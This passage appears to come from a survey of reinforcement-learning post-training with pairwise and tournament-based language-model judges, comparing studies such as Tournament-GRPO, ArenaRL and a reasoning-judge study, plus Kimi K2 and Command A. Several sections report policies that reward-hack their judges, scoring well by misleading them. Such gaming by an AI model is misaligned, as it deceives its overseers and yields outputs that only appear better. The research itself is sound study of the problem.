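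The convergence proofs described earlier do not cover this procedure, and some of the runs below have no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy.

The reward curve does not help detect problems either. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group is always one half, however good or bad the responses become. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about their own rewards in *Tournament-GRPO* and rely on outside evaluation instead. With a scalar reward model, developers can at least see the training score rise.

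### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested language-model judges with the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for scalar reward models. (This is not the Liu group that studied Condorcet winners.) Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It labeled the data for training smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and later graded the trained policies on 1,000 new prompts.

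In most experiments the judge gave each response a score from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges produced the score immediately, while the reasoning judges first wrote an analysis. They had learned to do this by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning on its scores. The policies were three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

With non-reasoning judges of every size, most policies reached the highest possible score under their training judge, but by the end of training all of them scored badly under the gold judge. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

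How well a judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict which of these would happen. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Ends low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | Ends low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Ends low |
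| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Judges that wrote more analysis also produced better results. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens of analysis led to more severe reward hacking than one that wrote 200, and the judge that wrote nearly 1,000 produced the best results.

The team then repeated the experiment with pairwise judges and group win rates as the reward. This took about six times as long as training with scores, so they tested only 8-billion-parameter judges and one policy, Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out pairs, the non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning judge agreed with it 94.8% of the time. Because group win rates always average one half, the team tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

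As with scores, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking, while the one trained with the reasoning judge did well under the gold judge. Overoptimization occurred even though the payoff could not exceed one, the opponent improved with the policy, and the judge was right on nine out of ten ordinary pairs. A judge that accurate can still produce a false Condorcet winner, because this takes only a few errors on the right pairs.

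The team also ran the policies trained with reasoning judges on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge (8B) | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring reasoning judge (4B) | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
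| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, trained with the reasoning judge, appears to match o3, one of the strongest models of 2025. It scored this well partly by misleading the judges, so Liu and colleagues warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark.

The gold judge was also a poor check on these policies, because the reasoning judges had been trained to imitate its reasoning and probably share some of its errors. The large gap between the two Llama policies on hard prompts is difficult to interpret too. Their training judges differed in size, and Arena-Hard compares pairs of responses, so it was closer to the pairwise policy's training.

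### ArenaRL and the case against absolute scores

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, explain why comparisons might give a better training signal than absolute scores. As a policy improves, its responses become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. Repeated scores of the same response then vary about as much as the scores of different responses. GRPO divides by the scores' small standard deviation, which amplifies this noise. Pairwise rewards have the same problem if the judge can't tell the responses apart, so the argument depends on judges being more reliable when they see both responses together.

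To save comparisons, ArenaRL ranks each group of responses with a seeded knockout tournament. The judge first compares every response with the same baseline, which the policy wrote without random sampling. The results determine the seeds, which keep strong responses apart in the early rounds. With groups of eight, this takes 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs. On travel planning, the resulting policy won 32.5% of comparisons with reference answers, against 32.9% when the judge compared all pairs during training.

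The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Qwen3-Max, a much stronger model, as the judge. GRPO and a variant called GSPO used the same judge to score each answer separately. The reference answers for the first two tasks came from strong closed models:

| | Travel planning, win rate | Research reports, win rate | Research prompts with a valid report | Writing, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
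| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO, absolute scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO, absolute scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

These gains are large, but the methods differed in more than the type of judgment. ArenaRL's judge also read the policy's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO saw only the final answer. On research reports, the win rates count only valid reports, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 prompts. Much of ArenaRL's advantage on this task came from finishing its reports, since the other models often ran out of room. An absolute score can also penalize an unfinished report, so it is unclear why training with scores made this problem worse.

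For travel and research, Qwen3-Max was also one of the two evaluators. The team averaged its results with those of Claude 4 Sonnet. The models' verdicts agreed with human verdicts 73.9% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the policy did not just overfit to its judge. This is some evidence, but the disagreements could still systematically favor ArenaRL's policy, and the overall agreement rate would not reveal that. The results tables do not include response lengths, although the team names length bias as a weakness of absolute scoring.

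### Tournaments against absolute scores and full comparison

*Tournament-GRPO* comes closer to a controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search the web and write research reports. Every method used the same prompts, the same group size of eight, and the same judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The methods differed only in how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards.

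In the simplest tournament, the judge compares reports in pairs, and each winner gets a point and advances until one report remains. The team repeats the tournament M times with new random pairings and adds up the points. This favors the best report over the others much more than a win rate does. With a consistent judge, the best of eight reports always gets three points per tournament and the second best gets 1.4 on average, while their win rates would be 100% and 86%. Reports also face stronger opponents as they advance, so the payoff is no longer the win rate against the current policy. A false Condorcet winner would still win every tournament.

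The table shows overall scores on Deep Research Bench. Its tournaments are of a second kind, in which the judge picks the best two of every four reports until only two remain. The last column comes from a Qwen3 model that had no part in training these policies:

| Reward | Training judge, epoch 1 | Training judge, epoch 2 | Unseen judge, epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one absolute score per criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 |
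| GDPO, a variant that normalizes each criterion separately | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| Tournament, M = 1 | 48.8 | 53.1 | 38.6 |
| Tournament, M = 2 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 42.0 |
| Tournament, M = 3 | 42.6 | 46.0 | 38.7 |
| Tournament, M = 4 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 43.1 |

The full pairwise win rate led the best absolute method by 3.5 points after one epoch, but the two were level after the second. The reported gain of 4.5 points is over the pairwise win rate and comes from the best of ten tournament settings, which scored 55.1 and led GDPO by 4.4 points. The ten settings averaged 51.8 after the second epoch, only about one point above the pairwise win rate and GDPO. Chance may explain much of the difference between settings, since each had a single training run and the best one after the first epoch, a tournament of two-report comparisons with M = 3, fell from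 52.3 to 47.8 after the second, below both the pairwise win rate and GDPO.

The results under the unseen judge are better evidence. All four tournaments in the table beat every other method there, so the gains were not specific to the training judge, though the two judges come from the same family and may share biases. The two judges ranked the absolute methods quite differently. GRPO with one score per criterion was the best absolute method under the training judge after one epoch, but the worst trained policy under the unseen judge. Among the tournaments, M = 2 and M = 4 were the best two under both judges.

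The advantage was smaller on another benchmark, HealthBench-Professional, where the best tournament scored 52.5, the pairwise win rate 51.7 and the best absolute method 50.6. Training with all pairs took 89 hours, two-report tournaments with M = 3 took 68, and absolute scoring took about 11. Several absolute-scoring runs would therefore fit in the time of one pairwise run, but the study does not test whether the extra runs would close the gap. Its tables also omit report lengths.

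### Variety has to be paid for

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play characters and measured variety as well as quality. Their method splits eight responses into four pairs, and a language model judges each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, the pair does not count. A second reward goes to responses that differ in meaning from others in the group.

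The next table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model. Language models rated the responses from 0 to 5 on how well they matched the character's style and on how reasonable their content was. The last column is the average number of clusters when responses to the same prompt are clustered by meaning.

| Training | Character style | General quality | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
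| GRPO, absolute scores | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Pairwise reward only | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Pairwise and diversity rewards | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Absolute scores and diversity reward | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

With the pairwise reward alone, the model did better than GRPO on both ratings but gave slightly less varied responses. So comparing responses with each other did not make this policy randomize, and the extra variety came from directly rewarding diversity. This does not contradict the theory, since nobody checked whether the judge's preferences lacked a Condorcet winner. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity reward lowers general quality, and combined with absolute scores it produced many different responses that fit the character poorly.

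The method discourages long answers by telling the judge to ask for concise replies and by reducing a winning response's reward the longer it is relative to the shortest winner in its group. But in the paper's examples, the model trained this way writes much longer replies than the one trained with GRPO. When asked, in the role of an emperor, which behavior is immoral, the GRPO model answers in a few short sentences, while the other model gives long speeches, some with stage directions. The length rule may be too weak to prevent this. Before the diversity reward is applied, a winner twice as long as the shortest still gets half the full reward, while a loser gets a full penalty, so a longer reply increases the reward whenever it turns a loss into a win. However, the examples are hand-picked, and the paper does not compare average lengths.

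### What developers report about released models

Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a released model trained partly on its own judgments. The developers used ordinary rewards for tasks with checkable answers and had K2 act as its own critic on open-ended tasks. According to a summary also titled *Kimi K2*, the model first learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data, then ranked its own responses by comparing pairs against rubrics, some of them written by human annotators. Ranking a model's own samples in pairs gives the same kind of signal as a group win rate, except that the model being trained is also the judge.

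The commentary *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) praises this approach and argues that good categories can be specific enough to resist gaming. The reasoning-judge study gives some reason to doubt this, since detailed criteria from the gold judge made a non-reasoning judge more accurate but did not stop reward hacking. A model that judges itself may also reinforce its own preferences. If K2's critic favored confident answers, training would make K2 more confident, and the same critic would score that as an improvement.

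Moonshot's current practice is less clear. The company had not disclosed Kimi K3's training methods when it launched the model in July 2026, but it promised a technical report, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

Cohere's report *Command A* (2025) describes an explicitly game-theoretic objective, called SRPO:

min over π of max over π† of E[P(y₂ ≻ y₁) − β·KL(π†‖μ) + β·KL(π‖μ)].

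The policy π writes a response y₁, and a second policy π† reads it and writes an improved version y₂. π learns to write responses that leave little to improve. This game has the same structure as the one between a Leader and a Follower, so apart from the KL penalty, the objective favors hedging with one safe response over randomizing among several. The KL coefficient is β here and was written τ earlier.

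Cohere tried SRPO alongside DPO, IPO and SLiC, found that SRPO performed best across its evaluations, and chose an SRPO-trained checkpoint for the final instruction-following model. It gives no scores. The stated advantage of SRPO is that it does not depend on how often each response appears in the comparison data. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced the method, derives this for the exact solution. In the paper's small experiment with finite data, the learned policy still changed slightly when the sampling changed, and no objective can recover comparisons that are missing from the data.

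Command A's training also mixed several approaches. Cohere built preference pairs from annotators' ratings of individual responses and experimented with pairs chosen by a scalar reward model. One scorer's ratings can't form a cycle, so much of the data may have contained few cases where a preference game and a score disagree. Cohere also used a Bradley-Terry reward model for later online training. If Command A were unusually cautious or wordy, readers couldn't tell from the report whether SRPO was the cause.

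ArenaRL is a third example from industry. On complex travel requests from Amap, Alibaba's map service, a "core business metric" rose from 69% to 80% with ArenaRL. The paper does not define this metric or give results on the same requests for a model trained with absolute scores.

To attribute a trait of a released model to its pairwise objective, a developer would need to train two copies from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and judge model. The judge would compare answers for one copy and give absolute scores for the other. People, or at least a judge from an unrelated model family, would then need to compare answers of similar length from the two copies. To check whether the model randomizes, the developer would also need many samples for each prompt, including prompts on which majority preferences are known to form a cycle.
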